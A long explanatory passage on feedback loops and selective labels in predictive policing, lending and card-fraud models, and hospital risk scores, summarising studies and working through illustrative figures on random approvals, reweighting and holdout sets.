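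With many areas, the filter would have to keep each crime with a probability inversely proportional to its area's share of patrols. If some areas get very few patrols, the filter would discard nearly all the crimes discovered in the others. Weighting crimes instead of discarding them would keep all the data, but a few crimes from rarely patrolled areas would then have a very large influence on the forecast.

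### Crimes that never reach the record

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols discover crime at its true rate and that residents report it at its true rate. They call this a generous assumption and acknowledge that their solution might fail without it.

Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers in A search more people and record twice as many discovered crimes per visit. The filtered urn would settle with two-thirds of the patrols in A, because the filter corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. Oakland's gap in drug arrests may well have come from differences in both.

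Reported crimes have a similar problem, which Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* by simulating crime in Bogotá. In a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol on about four years of the reported crimes. Each day, the model picked the 50 grid cells with the highest forecasts as hot spots.

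In Usaquén, where victims reported 13 per cent of crimes, the model found only 20.4 per cent as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where they reported 28 per cent, it found 126.1 per cent as many as there were. On average, a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. The simulation contained no patrols or discovered crimes, so feedback could not have caused these errors, which were present from the first forecast.

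Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts and Kennedy is mostly working and lower class, so the errors did not simply favour rich districts over poor ones. Akpinar and colleagues don't expect this pattern to hold in other cities.

The obvious correction is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but often picked the wrong cells, because it raises the forecast for every cell in a district by the same factor, regardless of where the missing crimes occurred. A proper correction would need a reporting rate for each cell, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that compares areas whose crime records otherwise look alike. This could help a reviewer decide where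 to look, but the paper warns that a divergence in reporting is not an estimate of missing crime.

Crime reporting can also become part of the loop. Ensign and colleagues treat reports as independent of where officers go, but Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that Milwaukee residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, reported far fewer crimes after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If heavy policing makes people less willing to call the police, the reported crime rate falls even when the amount of crime stays the same.

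Successful patrols have the same effect on the record. If officers deter burglars, residents have fewer burglaries to report, and the next forecast may move the officers elsewhere. This is a self-negating prediction, like the hospital's readmission score. Filtering discovered crimes doesn't help, because the missing burglaries never happened.

### The Los Angeles trial

Researchers with ties to PredPol answered the simulations in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analysed arrests during a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used only reported burglaries,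 car thefts and burglaries from vehicles.

The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the higher crime rate in the boxes the algorithm chose. The number of arrests per crime was about the same as on analyst days in two divisions and lower in the third.

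The trial is useful evidence about a real deployment, but it tested a narrower question than Lum and Isaac raised. If the algorithm and the analysts both sent officers to neighbourhoods that already had too many patrols, the trial would find no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether the arrests were biased, and that they lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

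The trial also could not have detected runaway feedback, because it mixed algorithm days and analyst days at random within the same divisions. A change in the crime record caused by one kind of patrol would have affected the forecasts for both. A test for feedback would have to keep some divisions on one method for months and compare how their records developed.

PredPol also objected to the choice of drug crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a 2017 company statement that its system did not use drug offences, traffic stops or arrests. Leaving out crimes that police mostly discover themselves is another way to correct the data as it enters the system, and it is simpler than the filter because it doesn't require knowing the patrol shares. A department that does this gets no forecasts for those crimes, and it still depends on residents to report the others evenly. Lum similarly argued in her reply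 for HRDAG that citizen reports can distort a forecast just as arrests can.

### From forecast to patrol

Not every police force followed PredPol's advice. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed 5.9 million of the software's predictions for 38 US cities and counties, and found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that the company advised agencies against including crimes that depend on an officer's discretion, but that agencies made their own decisions. A rule about which data to admit needs someone to enforce it, and PredPol left that to its customers.

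In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. MacDonald attributed this to people in those places reporting more crime. That could be true, but the Bogotá results show that more reports can mean either more crime or a greater readiness to call the police.

It is unclear how much the forecasts changed what officers did. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show officers responding to less than 2 per cent of predictions, though the records may be incomplete. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. Forecasts that officers ignore don't benefit the department, but they also can't shape the next day's data, so the loop may have been much weaker in these places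 than in the simulations.

The dates in The Markup's analysis suggest that 20 of the 38 departments had stopped using the product by the end of 2020, including Los Angeles that April. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

Dropping the software does not necessarily end the loop, because a department may go back to drawing hot-spot maps from the same records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime there, and the next day's patrols depended on the detected and reported crimes.

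Both approaches produced feedback. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average police share in five of the eight. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it could do worse over a longer period. The evidence is mixed, because in five settings the racial gap in police share grew fastest under hot-spot maps based on a single month of records. In some settings the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

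In the settings that included reports, the Baltimore simulation gave every crime the same 40 per cent chance of being reported. It therefore left out the unequal reporting that caused the errors in Bogotá, and the comparison might change with local reporting rates.

Police forces still use predictive tools. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police have used them since around 2018 without first evaluating how they might behave there over the long term. The researchers recommend that cities run simulations on their own records before adopting such a system. European law now prohibits some predictions about which individuals will commit crimes.

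Pechtold (2025), in *Feedback Loops in AI-Based Decision-Aid Systems*, simulated feedback loops in police decision aids other than patrol maps, where errors could be corrected from one round to the next. The loop left the privileged group with better model outputs.

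## Lending, payment fraud and the approval of some refusals at random

Police can learn about crime on a street they don't patrol if a resident calls. A lender has no similar way to learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a card processor has no similar way to learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Either company could learn about such cases by approving a few that its model would refuse. The payment company Stripe has described how it does this for card fraud.

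### Why wrongful refusals survive retraining

A default on an approved loan enters the training data, so the next model can correct for it, but a wrongful refusal leaves no such record. Retraining can therefore remove wrongful approvals while leaving wrongful refusals in place.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls running into this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record which was right. It had no such record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved. D'Amour points out that the visible errors mostly harm the lender, while the invisible ones mostly harm the applicant. The lender therefore has little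 financial reason to look for the invisible errors.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave selective labels their name. Statisticians distinguish two forms of the problem. If the decision depends only on recorded features, the outcomes are "missing at random", a confusing term because the refusals needn't be random. The outcomes are "missing not at random" if the decision also depends on unrecorded information related to the outcome, such as a court judgment that the lender checked by hand.

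More data from approved cases doesn't solve either form. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank that sees applicants' FICO scores (US credit scores) and needs at least 70 per cent of its loans repaid to make a profit. The bank starts by lending only to applicants above a fixed score. It then fits a model to the repayments and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70 per cent. The researchers drew 10,000 scores for each starting threshold, so a shortage of data could not explain the results. With a starting threshold of 650 or more, the rule the bank learned was nearly useless to it. But the rule gave Black and white applicants equal approval rates, so an audit that compared only those rates would have found nothing wrong.

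Lower starting thresholds worked much better in this example, but a new bank wouldn't know which threshold to start with, and with any fixed threshold it still wouldn't learn whether the people below it would repay. Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to correct a bad start. If the first rule is too strict, and each update approves only people whom the previous rule would have approved, no number of updates reaches the best rule. Some learning algorithms behave this way whenever the model makes no errors on its training data, because they change the model only in response to errors. Models rarely fit real repayment data without error, and a model may extrapolate below the threshold and approve someone there, but only by luck.

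### Giving every case some chance

The bank could get an unbiased sample by tossing a coin to decide its first applications, but this would be very expensive. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that it only needs to give every kind of case some chance of approval, however small. It could also approve every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse, provided the order of applications is unrelated to risk.

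The lender then corrects for the unequal chances by inverse propensity weighting. If it approved case i with probability pᵢ, that case counts 1/pᵢ times. A case with a 5 per cent chance of approval is absent from the data 95 per cent of the time and counts 20 times when it does appear, so on average it counts once. (The filter for discovered crimes rests on the same principle.) With these weights, the lender can estimate the profit per applicant of a rule it has never used:

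profit(π) = (1/n) × the sum of π(xᵢ) × (yᵢ − c) / pᵢ over the approved cases

Here n is the number of applicants, π(xᵢ) is the probability that the new rule would approve applicant i, and c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even, which is 0.7 in the FICO example. In that example, a repaid loan (y = 1) earns 0.3 and a default loses 0.7.

Under a fixed threshold, pᵢ is zero for every refusal, and weighting cannot make up for cases that never appear. This helps explain why, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew.

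A lender needs to randomise only its decisions on applicants it would otherwise refuse. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it wasteful, and hard to justify to applicants, to deny loans at random to people whom the model expects to repay. One of their rules approves everyone above the threshold, and approves people below it with a probability that falls as their predicted risk rises. They tested such rules in a simulation on court records from Broward County, Florida, where approval meant release and the bad outcome was rearrest within two years. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds the randomised rules had the higher average payoff, even counting the losses from their early experiments. The researchers treated the records as ground truth, although they acknowledge that the records probably suffer from selective labels too.

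### How Stripe lets some suspected fraud through

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained why Stripe needed random approvals. He described a company that trains a fraud model, blocks every payment with a score above 50, and replaces the model a year later with one trained on the same features with the same algorithm. The second model is much worse, mainly because the first model has removed most of the fraud from the second model's training data. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat said this would not account for such a large drop. The abstract of another Stripe talk, published by the data science conference series PyData, describes new models that would "forget" how to detect fraud.

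In his invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and about 80,000 of those are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through. If the company blocks everything above 50, the next training set contains only the 10,000 frauds that the old model missed, out of about 90,000.

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5 per cent of the payments that scored above the threshold, and to give each a weight of 20 in training and testing. Suppose a model marks 10,000 payments for blocking and 500 of them are let through. If 300 of the 500 prove fraudulent, an estimated 6,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and 4,000 were legitimate. The standard error of that 60 per cent share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 56 and 64 per cent. If each fraud costs $100, the 300 frauds let through cost $30,000.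 Halving the standard error would require letting through four times as many payments, which would cost $120,000.

Fraud is so rare that 40 per cent of a model's blocks can be mistakes even when it blocks few legitimate payments. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at around one payment in 1,000, and wrongful blocks at 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that is roughly 1,000 frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments blocked. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes. These figures are rounded and may not describe the same set of payments, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

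Manapat described letting through a uniform 5 per cent as wasteful. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and reveals little, while a payment with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate. Stripe therefore gave payments with higher scores a lower probability of passing. The table applies this idea to the 10,000 payments above, on the assumption that 4,000 have scores near the threshold and a 30 per cent fraud rate, and the other 6,000 have high scores and an 80 per cent fraud rate.

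| Group and chance of passing | Payments passed | Frauds among them | Weight | Estimated frauds in group | Standard error of fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near threshold, 5% | 200 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 3.2 points |
| High scores, 5% | 300 | 240 | 20 | 4,800 | 2.3 points |
| Near threshold, 10% | 400 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 2.3 points |
| High scores, 2% | 120 | 96 | 50 | 4,800 | 3.7 points |

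The falling probability lets through 216 frauds instead of 300, which saves $8,400. It also makes the estimate more precise near the threshold, where the company is most likely to change its policy, and less precise for high scores. In this example, 2,800 of the 4,000 payments near the threshold are legitimate. Approving that whole group would let in $120,000 of fraud, so the change would make money if the average legitimate sale were worth more than about $43 to the merchant. The company can also use the same records to test any number of other thresholds and models, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions in use.

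Very small probabilities make the estimate noisy, though. A fraud that passes with probability p adds 1/p to the estimated total if it passes and nothing if it doesn't, so its contribution has a variance of (1 − p)/p. The variance is 19 when p is 5 per cent, but 9,999 when p is one in 10,000. When Stripe tracked its model's performance over a rolling window of 90 days, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight (1/p) entered or left the window.

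Fraudsters can also retry. If each attempt has a separate 5 per cent chance of passing, someone who tries a stolen card ten times has a 40 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts by the same person also break the statistical assumption that cases are independent. Manapat's solution was to make one random choice to allow or block each checkout session, and apply it to every attempt in that session.

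### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders lose money when randomly approved applicants default, so they have long tried to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid from the data they already have, a practice known as reject inference. Most studies have tested it on accepted applicants, which doesn't show how well it works for rejected ones. Kozodoi and colleagues had a better test because Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. They trained models on the ordinary accepted loans, with various corrections, and tested all of them on the random sample.

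The table gives two of their measures. The first is the share of bad loans among the applicants each model rates safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 per cent. The second, AUC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen bad applicant as riskier than a randomly chosen good one.

| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Leaves them out | 23.9% | 0.798 |
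| Label all as bad | Assumes every one would default | 31.4% | 0.668 |
| Hard cutoff | Labels each as good or bad by the old model's score | 24.6% | 0.803 |
| Parcelling | Groups them by score and assumes a default rate for each group | 24.0% | 0.804 |
| Heckman model | Models the approval decision together with repayment | 23.8% | 0.803 |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% | 0.804 |
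| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels a selected few, in rounds | 22.1% | 0.817 |

Most of the corrections made almost no difference, and assuming that every refused applicant would default made the results noticeably worse. The small effect of most corrections is unsurprising, because a new model trained on labels derived from the old model's scores mostly learns what the old model already predicted.

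Kozodoi and colleagues propose their own method, bias-aware self-learning. It first discards the refused applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, because guesses about their outcomes would be unreliable, and those who most resemble the accepted ones, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the cases it predicts with the most confidence, marking more as bad than as good. A stronger model is trained on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until that model's estimated performance stops improving. The method lowered the share of bad loans by 1.8 percentage points compared with no correction, which the researchers describe as a modest gain on a hard problem. In simulations where every outcome was known, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selective labels.

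Unrecorded reasons for refusal change how the methods rank. When staff in the simulation overrode more than about 20 per cent of the model's decisions because of a hidden feature, the Heckman model did better than self-learning. When overrides were few, the Heckman model did very badly. A lender usually can't tell from its own data which situation it is in.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose another way to fill the gaps, which treats consistency among human experts as a sign that their decisions are correct. This could work for diagnoses that any doctor would make, but it would fail if loan officers all shared the same mistaken belief about a group of applicants.

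Inferring the outcomes of refused applicants was more useful for testing models than for training them. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, a test on accepted applicants alone predicted that 1.4 per cent of approved loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21 per cent. Their method also tests on refused applicants. It draws a random outcome for each one, using the probability implied by the old model's score, then calculates the new model's performance and averages the results over many draws. On the Monedo data, this reduced the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

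The researchers estimate that a lender using this test to choose its acceptance rate could earn up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent. They also report a gain of $29.27 on an average loan of $375, but 5.67 cents per dollar on $375 is only about $21, so the larger figure is doubtful. The test still relies on the old model's scores for people whose outcomes nobody has seen. Without Monedo's random approvals, the researchers could not have shown that the test worked on real loans.

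### Learning from differences between decision-makers

A lender that can't approve applicants at random can still learn some of the missing information from the natural variation between human decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which starts from the most lenient decision-makers because they leave the fewest outcomes hidden. Suppose two loan officers receive similar applicants, and one approves 80 in every 100 while the other approves 60. The lender can have the model refuse the 20 it rates riskiest among the lenient officer's 80, then compare defaults among the remaining 60 with defaults among the strict officer's 60. This works even if the officers used information that isn't in the file. It cannot test whether the model would do well with applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

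D'Amour explains a newer method that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 and applied to bail decisions. It uses a trial that randomly assigns cases to human decision-makers with or without advice from an AI system. Suppose each group handles 1,000 loan applications. Officers without the advice approve 600, of which 540 are repaid, and officers with it approve 650, of which 580 are repaid. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But because the assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same number of good applicants, so the advice must have prevented about 40 wrongful refusals. It also led to ten more defaults. The lender can weigh the prevented refusals against the extra defaults without approving anyone whom an officer wanted to refuse.

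The trial can't show exactly how well an AI system would perform if it decided alone. Suppose the system would approve 100 of the 1,000 applicants whom the officers refused. Those 100 might all repay or all default. If the two kinds of error count equally, the system's error rate on the 1,000 cases could be anywhere from ten percentage points lower than the officers' to ten points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining outcomes from both groups in the trial, but some uncertainty remains because neither group of officers approved everyone the system would approve.

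These methods also assume that an outcome depends only on the decision and not on how it was made, and so does the use of random approvals. If a lender's staff know which loans were approved at random and chase those borrowers harder for payment, refused applicants will look safer than they are.

### Who pays for the experiment

When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the merchant loses the money. A processor that lets suspected fraud through therefore experiments at its merchants' expense, unless it refunds them. Manapat suggested a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month, for fraud that the processor deliberately lets through. The merchants may later gain from a better model, and they can't easily get the same knowledge themselves. Stripe warns merchants who write their own rules for allowing payments that they cannot know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent.

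Ravelin, which sells fraud prevention software, calls it "extremely high risk" to let a control set of payments through with no fraud prevention. It recommends instead watching the share of payments blocked and the share that customers later dispute. Both figures are easy to collect, but a rise in blocked payments could mean that the model is catching more fraud or that it is turning away more legitimate customers. Stripe's version is less risky than the one Ravelin describes, because it can let through almost none of the payments with the highest fraud scores and stop when the budget runs out.

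Approving loans at random can harm borrowers as well as the lender. About 1,300 of the 1,967 customers in Monedo's random sample fell at least three months behind. In their profit estimates, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33 per cent interest. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, it loses about $155 on each default and earns about $65 on each repaid loan. The random sample would then have lost Monedo about $158,000, or $80 a loan, though this includes customers it would have accepted anyway. A lender can plan for such a loss, but borrowers who fall behind may end up with a worse credit record and may never learn that the lender's model had predicted they would fall behind. About 670 customers did repay, probably including some whom the ordinary process would have refused.

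The results of random approvals describe only the people who apply under the current rules. In an economic model described by Microsoft Research, people decide whether to gain a qualification based on their chance of being accepted. If a university sets its admission threshold too high for one group, fewer people in that group find it worth preparing. Admitting a few rejected applicants at random would correctly show that many are unqualified, but not how many would have prepared under a fairer threshold.

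Random approval is hardest to defend when one bad outcome can ruin someone or harm a third party. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin flip, and say that a wider ethical debate is needed before anyone randomises decisions in criminal justice. A large loan secured on the borrower's home also seems a poor candidate for random approval, because a default could cost the family the house. Exposing people to the risk is also wrong if the sample is too small to change any later decision.

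A lender can limit the harm by offering smaller loans or by excluding applicants who clearly can't afford the repayments, but both precautions reduce what it learns. Someone who repays $200 might not manage $2,000, and the lender will still have no repayment data on the excluded applicants when it trains the next model.

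## Medical risk scores and patients kept outside their influence

Unlike a lender that refuses a loan, a hospital usually finds out what happened to the patients it scored, but the score may have affected their outcomes. One remedy is to train the next model only on a holdout set, here a random group of patients who get no score.

### A warning that works and a treatment withheld

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented cases to illustrate a self-negating and a self-fulfilling prediction.

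In one case, a model predicts that a ward patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the prediction is recorded as a false alarm. More effective treatment therefore makes the model appear less accurate, and the hospital may stop using a model whose predictions were helping to prevent harm.

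The other case concerns ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent. A patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant scores 9 per cent, doesn't get ECMO, and dies. After five years, the hospital retrains its model, and the new model predicts a zero chance of survival for such patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no recent data from transplant patients treated with it that could show the improvement.

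### When measured accuracy rises and patients do worse

Hospitals that check a model after release often look at its AUC, which here measures how well the predictions separate survivors from patients who died. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) showed that the AUC can rise because the model is harming patients.

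In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for those who a model predicts will live longest, based on how fast their tumours grow. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken it away from the patients whom the treatment was helping.

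The figures below are made up to show the effect, with equal numbers of patients in the two groups.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survival, slow tumours | Six-month survival, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours has halved, and the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

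A falling AUC can mean that a model is helping patients. If nobody received a treatment before, and the model directs it to high-risk patients, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's, which makes the groups harder to tell apart and lowers the AUC. To interpret a change in AUC, a reviewer needs to know who got the treatment before the model was introduced and who gets it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out which changes mean harm, but only for two groups of patients where everyone or no one was treated before, and few real wards are that simple.

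A calibration check, which compares predicted and observed rates, would at least show that something had changed, because the centre predicted 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours and observed 20. But if the centre then refitted the model, predictions and outcomes would match again, as they do at the stable readmission score.

The paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated on the old data and remains so once it guides treatment, it has changed no group's outcomes. Either the same patients get the treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. A hospital therefore can't expect a model to improve outcomes and also keep its original calibration after release.

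### Naive updating

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) study what happens when a hospital refits a risk score to patients whose care the score has already influenced, without correcting for that influence. They call this naive updating, a term some of them introduced in 2021.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use ASPRE as their main example. It is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. It uses measurements from early ultrasound scans, and doctors prescribe aspirin to women at high risk. The researchers exaggerate the numbers to make the problem visible. Suppose a group of women has a 60 per cent risk under ordinary care, in which doctors give some of them aspirin on their own judgement. The score flags the whole group, nearly all of them get aspirin, and the risk drops to 2 per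 cent.

A naive update then gives the group a score of 2 per cent. Doctors who see it feel reassured and prescribe less aspirin than they did before the score existed. The women's risk then rises to, say, 70 per cent, which is higher than if the score had never been built.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared three strategies in a simulated population whose true risks drifted over 50 units of time. The strategies that updated the score did so every ten units. Without updates, excess harm grew as the score went out of date. It grew much more steeply with naive updating. With a holdout set, it stayed low except for a short rise each time some patients went without a score. The researchers chose the drift and the effect of treatment, so the results show how the strategies compare under those assumptions and don't measure harm in any real hospital.

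### Care without the score

Before each update, the health service picks a holdout set of patients at random and doesn't calculate risk scores for them. Their doctors can still prescribe anything they would prescribe to other patients. The service then trains the new model only on data from these patients and uses it to score everyone outside the next holdout set.

The result is an estimate of risk under ordinary care, which is different from the risk with no treatment at all. (In the earlier readmission example the two coincide, because only the score prompts follow-up, and a holdout set would recover the 0.6.)

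Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that it isn't good enough to train on patients who received a score but no treatment, though this might seem easier. A small example suggests why. In a group of 200 patients with identical records, half look sicker to the doctor at the bedside. Treatment halves the risk of a bad outcome, and doctors mostly treat the patients who look sicker, so the untreated patients look healthier on average than the full group.

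| Patients | Risk if untreated | Treated | Bad outcomes among treated | Untreated | Bad outcomes among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look sicker | 60% | 80 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Look less sick | 20% | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 40% | 100 | 26 | 100 | 28 |

A model trained on the untreated patients would estimate the risk without treatment at 28 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent, because doctors have already treated most of the sickest patients for reasons that aren't in the record.

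Random selection avoids this, but the score can still affect holdout patients indirectly. A doctor who has used it for years may have learned which patients it flags and may treat similar patients the same way when no score appears. Assigning holdout patients to separate doctors or hospitals would reduce the problem.

### How many patients to hold out

A small holdout set produces an inaccurate model for everyone else, while a large one leaves many people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

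cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n patients. This cost could be the number of adverse events, or it could include the expense of treatment.

A simpler version shows how the best size comes about. Let each holdout patient cost 1, let the cost of prediction errors for everyone else fall as 1/√n, and assume n is small compared with N. The total is then roughly

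N/√n + n

Adding one more holdout patient raises the total by 1 and lowers the harm from errors by about N/(2n^(3/2)). The best holdout size, n, makes these two amounts equal, so n = (N/2)^(2/3).

The exponent depends on how fast errors shrink as n grows. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that the cost per patient is proportional to the squared error of the predictions, and that this error falls as 1/n. If the cost per patient is c/n, the best size is n = √(cN/k₁), which grows with the square root of the population.

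| Population | Best size if cost falls as 1/√n | Best size if cost falls as 1/n, with c = k₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 (6.3%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 (0.63%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |

Under either assumption, a larger population needs a smaller share of its patients in the holdout set. A national health service can therefore maintain one much more easily than a single hospital, which may have to pool patients with other hospitals. The actual sizes depend on the constants, though, and 32 patients would rarely be enough to train a useful clinical model.

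In the paper's analysis, a health service's total excess cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size, if the service updates the score more often as the population grows and chooses the holdout size well. A population 1,000 times as large would then have about 100 times the cost, compared with about 1,000 times under naive updating or no updating. This result assumes that the true risks drift. If they never changed, a well-fitted score would not need updating, and there would be no reason to hold anyone out.

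For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so the number of pregnancies between updates, N, is about 400,000. They estimate the best holdout size at 10,271 women, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438, and expect 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The expected number of cases hardly differs between the two sizes, so a health service doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Holding out slightly too many women is safer than holding out too few, because expected cases can rise faster when the set is too small.

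The paper gives two estimates of the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2 and 2.35 per cent. They imply between 8,800 and 9,400 cases if nobody had a score, so the updated score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200. The women in the holdout set would have about 17 to 32 more cases in total than if they had received scores. All of these figures are tentative because the researchers had no access to the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data designed to resemble it to estimate how accuracy improves with n.

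### Scotland's score for emergency admissions

Scotland has had to update a national risk score without a holdout set. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission) estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for almost the whole population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk. Version 3 came into use in 2012/13.

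In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 of the tool from the health records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. GPs had access to version 3 throughout that period, so the data could understate the risk of patients who had received extra care because of its predictions. Replacing version 3 entirely with version 4 could then take that care away from them.

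The team couldn't measure how large this effect was. Version 3 was so widely available that there was no comparable group of patients whose GPs had gone without it.

Ideally, they say, a GP would act on the version 3 score, then look at the version 4 score and act on that. Version 4 would then be predicting the situation it was trained on, in which a GP has already responded to version 3. They consider this impractical and propose showing GPs only the higher of the two scores. If a patient scored 40 per cent on version 3 and 25 per cent on version 4, the GP would see 40 per cent, and the patient would keep the extra care that may explain the lower score.

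The patient's risk may also have dropped for other reasons, such as a better drug. In that case, 40 per cent is too high and the GP may spend time on someone who doesn't need it. In the team's tests, taking the higher score made the predictions slightly less accurate and less well calibrated. That seems acceptable for one update, because an underestimate could leave a patient without care they need.

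The method seems less likely to work for a series of updates. Version 5 would learn from patients whose GPs had acted on the combined score, so its data would have the same problem, and taking the highest of all versions each time could only push scores upwards. If a score for the risk of death were self-fulfilling, the higher number might be the more distorted one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who include members of the SPARRA team, say that the approach does not generalise.

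Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. The team estimated that, if a fifth of admissions are avoidable, GPs using version 4 could prevent 3,000 admissions by intervening with about 1,500 fewer patients than under version 3. But if version 3 gave someone a high score and the GP then prevented the admission, the test counted that prediction as an error. Version 4 had learned from data in which such admissions were already missing, so the comparison may overstate its improvement.

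Models may need updating less often than the theory suggests. Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five later dates, the last in May 2017. Its accuracy did not fall significantly, provided they recalculated each person's score from current records. This supports leaving a model unchanged for several years, as Scotland did with version 3. But GPs were using version 3 throughout the test, so the result can't show whether the risks patients would have faced without any score had drifted.

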